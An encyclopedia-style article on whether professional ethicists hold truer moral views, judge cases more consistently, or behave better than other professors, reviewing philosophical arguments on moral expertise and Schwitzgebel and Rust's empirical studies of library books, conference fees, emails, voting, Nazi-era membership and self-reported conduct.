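# Whether Professional Ethicists Judge or Behave Better than Other People

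## What it would mean for ethicists to be better

Ethicists are professional philosophers, usually university professors, who specialize in ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with right and wrong. They teach and publish on moral questions, and some sit on hospital or government ethics committees. Since 2007, philosophers and psychologists have tested whether ethicists treat students and strangers better than other professors do, whether they live by what they teach, and whether their judgments on moral problems are more reliable than other people's. People have long expected the study of ethics to make a difference. Socrates pressed Athenians to examine how they lived, and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, lists Aristotle, the Stoics, Kant and the utilitarians among the later philosophers who thought their subject had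 practical implications.

To count ethicists, researchers can ask philosophers to classify themselves. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked everyone who answered their online questionnaire whether they were professors of philosophy and, if so, whether ethics was their primary specialization, an area of competence or neither. Of the 497 respondents with graduate degrees in philosophy, 104 said ethics was their primary specialization and another 167 said it was an area of competence.

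Ethicists then need a comparison group, and the choice of group affects what a difference would show. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 philosophers in other specialties and 167 professors from other departments. The other philosophers share the ethicists' general training in argument, so a gap between those two groups would suggest that something about ethics in particular is involved, while a gap between all the philosophers and the other professors would suggest the same about philosophy. Neither gap would prove that the training caused it, since people who go into ethics may already differ from their colleagues.

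### Four possible advantages

"Better" could mean at least four things, any of which can be true without the others. Ethicists might hold truer moral beliefs than other people. Their case judgments (verdicts on described situations, real or imagined) might be more stable. They might behave better. Or they might live more closely by their own beliefs, whatever those are.

A person can hold a true moral belief without acting on it or judging cases consistently. Suppose affluent people ought to give a good part of their income to famine relief. A woman may believe this, yet give nothing and change her mind about a particular appeal depending on whether the leaflet counts the children saved or the children lost.

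A person can also be consistent in their moral judgments without judging correctly or behaving well. A man who thinks only his own clan deserves honesty may apply that view to every case, however the cases are ordered or worded, while he cheats outsiders and, when it suits him, his clan as well.

Huckleberry Finn is an example of someone who acts well despite a false belief about what he ought to do. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck goes back and forth over whether to report the runaway slave Jim, concludes that he ought to, and helps Jim instead.

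Finally, a landlord might believe that he owes his tenants nothing beyond the lease, and leave an elderly couple without heating because the lease does not mention it. His conduct matches his belief exactly, but the belief is false and the conduct is bad. His opinions about other people's dilemmas may also depend on how the question is worded.

*Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* describes a related split in the philosophical literature. Some scholars think of a moral expert as someone who can help others reach an informed view, and others as someone who consistently acts well. Laypeople seem to lean toward the second idea. In *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, Schmittat and Burgmer found that people expected a moral expert to have a virtuous character more than formal qualifications, and expected the reverse of a medical expert.

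### Cases without an answer key

A direct test of the first advantage would put moral questions to ethicists and a comparison group and count the right answers. Marking the answers would be difficult. Schmittat and Burgmer observe that hard moral questions, unlike tennis matches or mathematical problems, have no clear result that shows who succeeded. They add that people who never learn whether they were right have little chance to improve, which makes it doubtful that a high level of expertise could develop at all.

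The best-known test cases show the difficulty. They descend from the "trolley problem", which Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman used three versions:

- **Switch.** A runaway boxcar is heading toward five people. Someone can flip a switch and divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person.
- **Push.** Someone can save the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path.
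- **Drop.** Someone can save the five by pulling a lever that opens a trap door and drops one person into the boxcar's path.

Each case sets one death against five. Yet many people find Push much worse than Switch, and one traditional principle would justify them. The Doctrine of the Double Effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. In Switch the death is a side effect, because the five would be just as safe if the sidetrack were empty. In Push the rescue works only because a body stops the boxcar. The same is true in Drop, so the Doctrine treats the two alike, although Push involves shoving a man with bare hands and Drop involves using a lever. Drop is useful because it separates the effect of using someone as a means from the effect of physical contact.

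About 60 percent of the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study agreed with the Doctrine of Double Effect, that it is worse to use one person's death as a means of saving others than to kill one person as a side effect of saving them. Scoring their answers therefore requires deciding whether the Doctrine is true, since about 40 percent of them were wrong if it is and about 60 percent were wrong if it isn't.

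One approach is to set aside the hard moral questions and look at whether people follow norms that nearly everybody accepts, such as those against lying and cheating. Violating such a norm is called counternormative behavior. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* covered eight everyday matters, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, answering students' emails, giving to charity and answering survey questions honestly. The list also included vegetarianism, on which there is no consensus. For vegetarianism, it is more informative to compare a professor's normative attitude, meaning what the professor says is good or bad, with what the professor eats. Researchers can make this comparison without deciding whether eating meat is wrong, because they measure each professor against that professor's own stated view.

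Measuring conduct by shared norms cannot show whether ethicists hold truer moral beliefs than other people. People who live by truer beliefs will behave better in the matters those beliefs cover, but where everyone already accepts a norm, ethicists have no truer belief to act on. A chemist knows as well as an ethicist that students deserve a reply. If ethicists behave much as other professors do, as the studies of observed conduct mostly find, they could still know more than their colleagues about abortion or the treatment of animals.

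The other approach is to test whether factors that should not alter a correct verdict influence people's judgments. Some philosophers maintain that biases found in untrained people do not discredit philosophers' own judgments about cases, a position known as the expertise defense. According to the experimental philosophers Tobia et al., this defense requires that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and that factors with no bearing on the truth be less likely to sway them.

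Two such influences recur in the experiments. An order effect is a change in judgment caused by the order in which cases are presented, for instance when people judge Switch more harshly because they have just read Push. A framing effect is a change caused by describing the same options in different words. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's version of the standard example, which comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. Program A will save 200 of them. Program B offers a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same choice described in terms of deaths, so they are told that 600 people will die under Program A. Each program saves 200 lives on average, and the wording does not affect what happens to anyone.

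Whether it is permissible to flip the switch does not depend on whether one reads that case first or second. If a person would approve of the act in one order and condemn it in the other, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing which. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read two kilos heavy. This reasoning also holds only if the factor being varied is irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss David Mandel's suggestion that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two wordings would describe slightly different options. They doubt that this explains their results, but leave open that some other reading might make the responses rational.

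### The argument over moral experts

Philosophers argued about whether ethicists should be expected to know better long before anyone ran these experiments. *Moral Experts* (Singer, 1972) attacked the view, dominant in English-speaking moral philosophy for decades, that philosophers have no special authority on moral questions. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgments express attitudes and cannot be true or false, so a philosopher may analyze them but has no special standing to make them. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers "have no special information not available to the general public" about right and wrong. As Singer later recalled, Broad had also compared ethical theory to the mathematics of a golf ball's flight, which nobody consults to play golf well. This comparison is about conduct rather than belief, so a person could accept it without accepting Broad's claim about information,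 or the reverse.

Singer's case starts from the fact that ordinary moral codes are imperfect. If a society had a perfect and undisputed code, a good person could follow it without reflection. In practice, values conflict. If a wealthy man overpays you by mistake, should you tell him or give the money to famine relief? Wanting to do the right thing does not settle the question. Similarly, to decide well whether to eat meat, Singer argues, one must find out how far animals can suffer and how farms treat them, decide which facts matter, combine those facts with a moral position, and watch for the bias that comes from liking meat. Because this is difficult, someone who has ample time for it and knows moral concepts and arguments can reasonably expect to reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone without that time and knowledge. Confused concepts produce confused arguments, and Singer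 thought moral philosophers had specific experience in avoiding such confusion.

Singer speaks of a better chance of reaching "the right decision, or at least a soundly based decision". A soundly based decision may still be wrong, since a careful argument from a false principle may end in a false conclusion. Singer's argument also does not imply that ethicists will behave better. Gilbert Ryle had objected that knowing right from wrong involves caring about it, so it is not a kind of knowledge in which anyone could be expert. Singer answers that caring is essential but not enough, as the many well-meaning and misguided people in history show. Time and practice in argument might supply what those people lacked, but would not obviously make anyone care more about doing right.

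The Canadian philosopher Kai Nielsen thought that even the intellectual advantage was an illusion. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) quotes a 1987 passage in which Nielsen denies that any technique or knowledge makes philosophers better equipped than novelists, lawyers or historians to deal with moral problems. Judged against Singer's list, he is about half right. Lawyers argue for a living, and political scientists often know more of the relevant facts. But ethicists do know moral theories better than their colleagues in other departments, which Mintz-Woo says should not be controversial.

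Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He rejects several familiar reasons for doubting that ethicists are experts, including the argument that they disagree too much among themselves. He argues instead that modern moral philosophy ultimately bases even its developed theories on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already understand and use, so philosophers have no private source of moral knowledge. He allows that philosophers may have a limited expertise, because only they can fully develop a set of moral judgments, but thinks that autonomy and democracy give them reason not to want other people to defer to them. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, disputes the argument from common sense.

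In one of Singer's own examples, a child is drowning in a shallow pond, and saving the child would ruin an expensive pair of shoes. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let the child drown. Most people also do not condemn those who decline to save a distant child's life at a comparable cost. Both beliefs belong to common sense, and it takes some skill to see that they conflict and to show that the obvious ways of reconciling them fail. Ethicists could have that skill even if Archard's premise is true. But the skill does not by itself show which belief is false, and Singer concedes that a person can escape the conflict by giving up either one, including the belief about the pond.

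*Philosophers in research ethics committees* names Singer and Gordon among the very few authors who have argued in print that philosophers' moral judgments are more likely to be true than other people's. Philosophers are more confident in private. *An empirical perspective on moral expertise* (2022), a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found wide agreement that philosophers are better at analyzing moral matters. Respondents disagreed about whether philosophers are also better at judging them, though the largest group thought so. This is evidence of what philosophers believe about themselves, and members of any profession have some interest in believing that they are better at their subject.

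### Strong and weak moral expertise

Mintz-Woo makes this division precise with the distinction between valid and sound arguments. In a valid argument, the conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not the premises are true. A sound argument is valid and has true premises.

Strong moral experts know, or at least reliably believe, the correct normative position, where a "position" may be any combination of moral theories, principles and judgments. They reliably infer correct and important moral conclusions from that position and the relevant non-moral facts. Weak moral experts know a set of positions that people take to be potentially correct and reliably infer what follows from each, but they need not know which is true. Both kinds of expertise come in degrees. Neither requires Singer's "time to think", which Mintz-Woo regards as something that commonly helps people acquire expertise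 but isn't part of having it, since an expert cook or chess player is often faster than a beginner.

Mintz-Woo claims only the weak kind for ethicists. A literary critic might hold the correct moral position as reliably as a philosopher does, and even if one group did hold it more often, there is no generally reliable way to tell which one. Ethicists can instead explain to the public what each theory commits its holder to, so that the public can weigh the theories.

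The two kinds of expertise predict different results. Strong expertise predicts truer beliefs by definition. It also predicts steadier case judgments, because a person who reliably reaches the correct verdict on Switch cannot often reach opposite verdicts depending on what she read first. Large order effects among ethicists would therefore count against strong expertise, at least for the kinds of case tested. Strong expertise predicts nothing about behavior unless we also assume that people act on what they believe. On many accounts of the mind, knowing what is good is separate from wanting it. One such account is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

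Weak expertise predicts much less. It implies that an ethicist's claims about what follows from what will be steady, but not that she has truer beliefs, behaves better or acts in line with her beliefs. She should say that the Doctrine of the Double Effect makes Push worse than Switch, whichever case she reads first. Her own view on flipping the switch is a separate, substantive judgment, and Mintz-Woo suspects that the biases found in philosophers affect such judgments more than they affect skill in drawing inferences. She could change her verdict on Switch after reading Push and still be right about what the Doctrine implies.

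## How ethicists behave when they are observed

People tend to describe their own conduct generously, so ethicists' accounts of how well they behave are doubtful evidence. Two philosophers, Eric Schwitzgebel of the University of California, Riverside, and Joshua Rust of Stetson University in Florida, therefore looked for traces of professors' conduct. They searched library catalogs, voter rolls and conference accounts, counted the cups that audiences left behind, and sent professors emails that seemed to come from students. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) acknowledge that they had led every quantitative study of the subject published by then, and that independent researchers had not yet confirmed the results.

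### Missing library books

The earliest study, Schwitzgebel's *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), compared how often ethics books and other philosophy books go missing from libraries, on the assumption that losing or keeping a library book is usually a small wrong. It covered 275 titles that a leading philosophy journal reviewed between 1990 and 2001, 126 in ethics and 149 in other parts of philosophy. Late in 2006 Schwitzgebel and an assistant looked up every copy in the online catalogs of 32 academic library systems in the United States and Britain. They counted a copy as missing if the catalog listed it as missing or as more than a year overdue. Popular books have more chances to disappear, so the fairest figure is the number missing as a share of the copies off the shelf (on loan, overdue or missing). That share was 66 of 778 for ethics books and 52 of 910 for the others.

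Of the ethics books that had left the shelf, 8.5 percent were missing, compared with 5.7 percent of the other books. The ethics books were therefore about one and a half times as likely to be missing (a relative risk of 1.48). If they had disappeared at the same rate as the others, about 44 would have been missing instead of 66.

A gap of 22 books could be partly luck. The usual way to express this is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range around the observed difference whose width depends on how much such a difference would vary from sample to sample. For a proportion *p* in a sample of *n*, the typical variation, or standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*):

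- Ethics books: √(0.085 × 0.915 / 778) = 0.0100
- Other books: √(0.057 × 0.943 / 910) = 0.0077
- The difference: √(0.0100² + 0.0077²) = 0.0126, or 1.26 points

The interval is 2.77 ± 2.47 points (1.96 standard errors on either side), or from 0.3 to 5.2. If someone repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true difference. Zero lies just outside this interval, so researchers call the result statistically significant, but a true difference of half a point would lie inside it.

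The formula assumes that each book goes missing independently of the others, which may not be true. One dishonest borrower could take many books, and some titles are more likely to be stolen than others. Schwitzgebel found that three of the four off-shelf copies of Abbie Hoffman's *Steal This Book*, which was not in his sample, were missing. Ethics titles still did worse when he compared titles instead of copies. When he compared libraries, 12 had lost more ethics books and 6 had lost more of the others, a split that could easily be due to chance.

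A more basic objection is that the catalogs do not show who borrowed a book, so the people losing ethics books might not be ethicists. To address this, Schwitzgebel dropped any book that appeared in five or more bibliographies of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and kept obscure ones that few people outside the specialty would want. In the four law libraries in the sample, only 11 of the 157 ethics books off the shelf were missing (7 percent). That is below the overall rate for ethics, which is evidence against some philosophers' suggestion to him that law students were to blame. The borrowers were probably ethicists and their advanced students, in unknown proportions.

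Schwitzgebel also looked at pre-1900 classics in 13 American library systems. Of the ethics classics off the shelf, 16.7 percent were missing, compared with 8.4 percent of the other classics. Mill's *Utilitarianism* had the highest missing rate, at 31 percent, while the rate for Descartes's *Meditations* was under 6 percent. Undergraduates borrow many of these books, so this second comparison is weaker evidence about professors, but it makes luck a less likely explanation for the pattern.

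The word "steal" in the paper's title overstates the evidence. A missing book may be on the wrong shelf, and readers may take ethics books to the beach more often or lend them to more friends. Schwitzgebel lists such possibilities but sees no reason to believe any of them. He adds that their effects would have to be large to hide a real tendency among ethicists to take better care of books. This is a good argument against the view that ethicists are more careful than their colleagues, but weaker support for the view that they are more careless, because a fairly small difference in reading habits could produce a gap of 2.8 points.

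### Fees, litter and emails

Until recently the American Philosophical Association (APA), the main professional body for philosophers in the United States, relied on something close to an honor system to collect registration fees at its meetings. People could attend, and even speak, without paying. In *Are Ethicists Any More Likely to Pay Their Registration Fees*, Schwitzgebel (2013) compared the programs of the APA's Pacific Division meetings from 2006 to 2008 with the lists of people who had paid. About 74 percent of participants in ethics sessions had paid, compared with 76 percent in other sessions.

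*Ethicists No More Likely Than Non-Ethicists to Pay Their Registration Fees*, Schwitzgebel's preliminary report of 2012, explains that assistants encoded the names on both lists so that he could count matches without learning whether any particular colleague had paid. Members who registered in advance owed only $50 to $60. Ethicists appeared more often in sessions outside the main program, whose participants paid less reliably, which might have made ethicists look worse than they were. But within the main program, the two groups paid at the same rate, 77 percent.

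In *Ethicists’ Courtesy at Philosophy Conferences* (Schwitzgebel, Rust, Huang and colleagues, 2012), observers at APA meetings recorded whether people in the audience talked during a presentation, let the door slam when they came or went, or left cups and trash at their seats. Talking was rare, with 27 instances in 2,800 audience-hours (an audience-hour is one person listening for one hour), and about as frequent in ethics sessions as in others. People entering or leaving let the door slam 18 percent of the time in ethics sessions and 24 percent of the time in others, but the median rates per session were 18 percent and 15 percent. The overall rates are a poor guide because a single room with a heavy door can raise them.

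There was no general difference in litter either. Environmental ethics sessions were an exception, since only 2 of 67 people (3 percent) left trash, compared with 12 percent in all other sessions. At that higher rate, about eight of the 67 would have left trash. The difference could be due to chance, because the numbers are tiny and the researchers made enough comparisons that one or two should look significant by luck, though it would make sense for people who study pollution to litter less.

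In the largest study, *Ethicists’ and Non-Ethicists’ Responsiveness to Student Emails*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) deceived professors by sending them up to three short emails that appeared to come from undergraduates. One asked about office hours, one about who advised students in the department, and one about a coming course. The researchers tested the messages against spam filters and confirmed that over 90 percent of the addresses were in use. Ethicists answered 62 percent of the messages, other philosophers 59 percent, and professors in other departments 58 percent. With 3,109 messages sent, differences this small could be due to chance.

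Many of the same professors also filled in a questionnaire that asked what share of student emails they answered. About half claimed to answer every one, and more than four in five claimed to answer at least 95 percent. These claims had little to do with whether they replied to the test messages. Across all groups, the correlation between claimed and actual replies was 0.14, so the claims accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in replies. Among 122 professors who claimed to answer every email and had received all three test messages, 31 percent answered all three, 39 percent answered two, 25 percent answered one and 4 percent answered none, for an overall reply rate of about two in three. Ethicists' claims were no more accurate overall than the other professors'.

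Some recipients later objected that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they knew. If so, the gap between what they said and what they did is smaller than it looks. The comparison between ethicists and their colleagues is less affected, because an unfamiliar name should put off a chemist as readily as an ethicist.

### What a null result can exclude

The table gives five of these results as rates of failing, with intervals from Schwitzgebel and Rust. A negative difference favors the ethicists.

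| Failing | Ethics | Other philosophy | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book missing | 8.5% | 5.7% | +2.8 | +0.3 to +5.2 |
| Fee unpaid | 25.8% | 24.4% | +1.5 | −2.8 to +5.7 |
| Email unanswered | 38.3% | 40.8% | −2.5 | −6.7 to +1.7 |
| Cup left behind | 16.8% | 17.8% | −1.0 | −3.9 to +1.8 |
| Trash left behind | 11.6% | 11.8% | −0.2 | −2.6 to +2.2 |

Every interval except the one for books includes zero. Researchers call such a result null, meaning that they detected no difference, though one may still exist. We can rule out, with reasonable confidence, differences that lie outside the interval. For example, we can be fairly sure that ethicists are not ten points less likely than other philosophers to skip the registration fee, because a difference of −10 is far below the bottom of the interval. If they were two points less likely to skip it, this study would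 probably have missed the difference.

The same reasoning applies to the other null results. In all four cases we can rule out that ethicists fail half as often as other philosophers, but not that they fail a tenth less often. The data are therefore evidence against a large improvement in these matters from studying ethics, but they provide little evidence about a slight one. The talking measure is weaker still because it rests on only 27 instances. The true rate of talking in ethics audiences could be half that of other audiences, or more than twice as high. Schwitzgebel and Rust later pooled 17 measures to narrow the range.

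Two features of the studies make the uncertainty larger than the table suggests. First, a professor who ignores one email is likely to ignore the next, so three messages to one person provide less information than one message to each of three people. Second, the conference studies classified people by the session they attended, but ethicists and metaphysicians sometimes attend each other's talks. If ethicists made up 70 percent of the audience at ethics sessions and 30 percent elsewhere, and were ten percentage points less likely to leave a cup behind, the sessions would differ by only four points, which is about the largest advantage that the cup data allow. Mixed audiences cannot explain the email result, because in that study the researchers classified each professor individually.

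### Disputed norms and narrow comparisons

Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, count these as moral failings, though a critic might disagree. They follow Confucius, among others, in regarding polite and respectful daily behavior as an important part of morality. They also asked professors about emails, and between 83 and 85 percent of each group, including ethicists, said that failing to reply consistently to students was morally bad.

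Voting is more contentious, since some philosophers deny any duty to vote. But over 80 percent of the professors in the same survey thought regular voting morally good. For *Do Ethicists and Political Philosophers Vote More Often Than Other Professors?* (2009), Schwitzgebel and Rust searched local public voting records for the names of professors listed on university websites in California, Florida, Minnesota, North Carolina and Washington State. These records show whether a person voted, but not for whom. Schwitzgebel and Rust excluded any professor whose name matched more than one voter.

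Ethicists, other philosophers and professors outside philosophy all voted at about the same rate, roughly once a year. Political philosophers, who write about democratic institutions, did not vote more often than the rest, but political scientists voted about 10 to 15 percent more often. This shows that the method could detect a difference of that size between groups of professors, so crude records are unlikely to fully explain why ethicists showed none.

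Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* objects that the later questionnaire studies compared ethicists only with other professors, when being a professor might itself affect how people think and behave. It may well do so. In the California voting records, 82 percent of registered professors voted in the November 2006 general election, against 56 percent of registered voters in the state. If Schwitzgebel and Rust had compared ethicists with the general public, they would have found a large gap in the ethicists' favor, and nearly all of it would have had nothing to do with ethics. To find out what the study of ethics adds, researchers need to compare ethicists with people who have similar jobs and education.

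The complaint is stronger when people apply the results to a wider population. If professors already do most of what conscience requires in some matter, ethics can improve them only a little, and it might have more effect on other people. In California, the records covered only statewide elections, and many professors had voted in all of them, but leaving the state out did not change the result. Bioethics Today also points out that the samples leave out clinical ethicists, who advise doctors and families on actual cases. The studies therefore provide no evidence about how clinical ethicists behave.

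Comparing ethicists with other philosophers has a further limitation, because most philosophers studied some ethics as students. If all the benefit came from the first two ethics courses, both groups would have received it and would not differ. Professors from other departments are therefore an important second comparison group, and in the email and voting studies they behaved much as the philosophers did.

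### What colleagues think

Records of this kind miss behavior that colleagues know about but nobody writes down, such as bullying the secretary. At the APA's Pacific Division meeting in April 2007, Schwitzgebel and Rust set up a table near the book display, offered good chocolate to anyone who would fill in a short anonymous questionnaire, and collected 277 responses. *The Moral Behaviour of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust 2009) reports that some people, including an eminent ethicist who announced, "I'm being evil!", took chocolate without filling in anything.

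The questionnaire had two versions. In one, about half the respondents compared ethicists in general with other philosophers. Of these, 35 percent said ethicists behave better, 46 percent said about the same, and 19 percent said worse. Only 12 percent of ethicists said ethicists behave worse, while philosophers in other specialties split almost evenly, with 32 percent saying better, 38 percent the same, and 30 percent worse.

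General impressions of this kind may reflect a famous scandal, or a theory about what ethics ought to do for people, more than anything the respondent has seen, so the other version asked about individuals. Each respondent rated the ethicist in their department whose name came next after their own in the alphabet, and then a specialist in metaphysics (the study of what exists) or epistemology (the study of knowledge) chosen in the same way. Ethicists again favored ethicists, with 21 of 40 rating the ethicist higher and 9 rating the other colleague higher. Among philosophers with no specialty or secondary interest in ethics, 19 rated the ethicist higher, 19 rated the other colleague higher, and 12 rated them equally.

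Such impressions are imperfect evidence, because colleagues see each other mostly at work, and friendship and loyalty to their own field affect what they report. Ethicists may have rated ethicists more highly out of partiality, or possibly because they know them better. Philosophers in general also rated philosophers above non-academics of similar background, while none of the 11 non-academics who answered the general version thought that ethicists behave better than people like themselves. Still, the respondents do seem to have had ordinary decency in mind. When asked for the grounds of their ratings, they mentioned honesty, kindness, fairness and selfishness, and only 6 of 585 answers cited vegetarianism or veganism. Philosophers would probably have noticed if ethicists were strikingly kinder or more honest than their other colleagues, but they could have missed a modest difference.

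### Philosophers under Nazism

One could object that this evidence concerns small things. Schwitzgebel himself wrote that it would be absurd to draw confident conclusions about ethicists' character from library books. People who have thought hard about morality might forget to return a book, yet see more clearly than others when a great wrong is under way. In *Nazi Philosophers, World War I, and the Grand Wisdom Hypothesis*, Schwitzgebel (2020) chose to study German philosophy professors after 1932 because nearly everyone now agrees about the wrong and the records are good.

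The historical data come from George Leaman's *Heidegger im Kontext* (1993), which lists every German philosophy professor from 1932 to 1945 and summarizes their dealings with the Nazi regime. Schwitzgebel counted 179 who had completed the habilitation by 1932, a qualification beyond the doctorate that is roughly comparable to tenure in the United States. Of these, 58 (32 percent) joined the Nazi party. Estimates for all German professors range from about 21 to 25 percent.

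Twenty-two of the 179 philosophers were Jewish by the Nazis' definition and could not have joined the party. Of the other 157, 58 joined, or 37 percent. This figure better measures how many joined when they had the choice, but it is comparable to the 21 to 25 percent for professors in general only if that figure is corrected in the same way. At least 30 of the philosophers went further than party membership and joined the SA or the SS, the party's paramilitary organizations, or worked with the racial theorist Alfred Rosenberg.

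About a third of the 157 philosophers neither joined the Nazi Party nor suffered any severe penalty, though most of that third had at least a token affiliation, typically with the Nazi teachers' organization. The proportion was nearly as high among those still teaching after 1940, so the non-joiners were not mainly old men about to retire. A philosopher could usually keep a post without joining, and those who joined did so from conviction or for their careers.

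The comparison with other professors is much less secure. Leaman's list has no counterpart for the other disciplines, and Schwitzgebel's 58 include a few men who belonged to the SA or the SS but not to the party. Philosophers may also have faced unusual pressure. According to Knowles's *Categories of Complicity*, the Nazi education ministry regarded philosophy as "ideologically critical", but it imposed no single doctrine and encouraged professors with competing ideas of what philosophy could do for the regime. A philosopher might have felt watched or seen an opportunity. Schwitzgebel concludes only that philosophers were not especially less likely than other professors to support Nazism, not that they were more likely to.

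The figures also don't separate ethicists from other philosophers. Schwitzgebel did not try to separate them because the specialties were less distinct in the 1930s. Martin Heidegger, the best-known philosopher to join the Nazi Party, wrote about how one should live but also about many other subjects. If studying ethics made the few who concentrated on it less likely to join, a count of all philosophers could miss the effect.

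As a less formal example, Schwitzgebel cites the historian Fritz Ringer's account of German academics in 1914, when those of every political persuasion publicly welcomed the First World War. British and French philosophers seem to have been similarly keen. Bertrand Russell was a notable exception, and he lost his post and went to prison for his pacifism. Nobody has counted how many supported the war, so this is an impression.

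Counting party members also leaves out the people who resisted. Of the 99 non-Jewish philosophers who had not joined, the Nazis dismissed, imprisoned or otherwise severely punished 47. They executed one philosopher for resistance, and two died in concentration camps. Some were punished for opposing the regime and others for having a Jewish wife or an unwelcome political past, but the records often do not show the reason. Schwitzgebel knows of no comparable count for other disciplines, so philosophers may have been overrepresented among those who resisted.

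## Whether ethicists live by their own moral views

Library catalogs and email reply rates can show whether ethicists follow norms that most people share, but not whether they follow their own. A professor who ignores a student's email may see nothing wrong with that. To find out whether ethicists act on their beliefs, researchers have to ask them what they believe and, in most private matters, what they do.

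In February and March 2009, Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed professors in five American states about their moral views and behavior. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), they reported that ethicists held somewhat stricter views than their colleagues on some issues, but did not behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any issue. The fullest figures are in the 2011 manuscript of the same study, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*.

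### Views first, conduct later

The questionnaire went to 980 professors, and 573 of them (58 percent) returned it, in roughly equal numbers from ethics, the rest of philosophy and other departments. Respondents first rated actions such as "regularly donating blood" on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, with 5 as neutral. They then reported their own behavior. The online version had no back button, so respondents could not change their ratings after reaching the questions about their behavior, and the paper copies showed few signs of alteration. Asking for the ratings first protects them better than it protects the reports of behavior, because someone who has just rated eating meat as bad has a reason to remember eating little of it.

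The first action on the list was stealing $1,000 from a house where one is a guest, which the researchers included to anchor the bad end of the scale. Of the professors outside philosophy, 92 percent gave it the worst possible rating, compared with 74 percent of ethicists and 65 percent of other philosophers. The researchers doubted that philosophers are more lenient about theft, and suspected that people who spend their working lives on thought experiments about murder save the bottom of the scale for worse things. They therefore mostly compared how many people in each group rated an action bad, neutral or good, and gave little weight to small differences in average ratings. Those counts are not affected by an objection from Bioethics Today, which argues that averages of such ratings are meaningless because there is no real difference between choosing 7 and choosing 8. The objection is fair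 for any result that uses the whole scale.

The questions about conduct often came in pairs, with a general one that was easy to fudge and a specific one that was harder to fudge. For example, professors estimated how many meals a week included the meat of mammals, and then said whether their last evening meal had included any. The researchers also had outside evidence on three matters, from state voting records, the APA's membership list, and replies to their test emails. They replaced names with codes so that they could match people's answers to their records without learning who they were.

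### How far to trust the answers

Professors reported their voting accurately. Of those eligible, 98 percent said they had voted in the November 2008 presidential election, and the records almost always agreed for those the researchers could trace. Over a longer period, professors underestimated how often they had voted, perhaps because local elections and runoffs are easy to forget. The 88 people with complete records since 2000 remembered voting in an average of 9.2 elections but had voted in 10.6.

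They were much less accurate about whether they paid dues to the APA. Among philosophers who did not appear on the membership list, 44 percent of the ethicists and 39 percent of the others said they were members. The list may contain a few errors, but hardly that many. The test messages also showed that professors' claims about answering emails had little relation to whether they answered them.

The professors' reports of how often they eat meat can be checked against their last evening meal. If people who eat mammal meat once a week always eat it in the evening, about one in seven of them (14 percent) should have eaten it on a given evening. But 21 percent of those who reported one such meal a week had eaten it at their last evening meal. Among those who reported three a week, the figure was 51 percent, when it should have been at most 43. Either these professors ate more meat than they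 said, or many of them happened to answer the survey after an unusual dinner.

Between 86 and 89 percent of each group said it was bad to answer a survey dishonestly, and only 2 percent of ethicists, 4 percent of other philosophers and 2 percent of other professors admitted to having done it. When the researchers combined their checks, they found that 56 percent of both ethicists and other philosophers had given at least one suspicious answer, and 15 percent of both had given two or more. A suspicious answer is not necessarily a lie, since someone who eats beef once a week may well have eaten it last night. Oddly, though, the philosophers with two or more suspicious answers condemned survey dishonesty slightly more strongly than the rest did.

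The levels that professors report are therefore poor evidence of how much they really do. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, because the difference between groups stays the same if everyone exaggerates by the same amount. The checks suggest that the groups exaggerated about equally, but they are too coarse to prove it. On the combined measure, the true rates for ethicists and other philosophers could be ten points apart in either direction. Reports of charitable giving were not checked.

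### Stricter views, similar conduct

The table sets what each group said was good or bad beside what its members said they did.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called regularly eating mammal meat bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten it at the last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Called giving 10% of income to charity good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Had given at least 3% in 2008 | 66% | 42% | 63% |
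| Called regularly giving blood good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Had given blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Called it bad not to be marked as an organ donor | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Were marked as donors on their driver's license | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Called it bad not to speak to one's mother monthly | 73% | 74% | 71% |
| Had not spoken to her for over 30 days | 10% | 11% | 8% |

Ethicists were the group most inclined to see a moral question in an action. Of the nine actions that everyone rated, they called an average of 1.8 morally neutral, compared with 2.1 for other philosophers and 2.7 for other professors.

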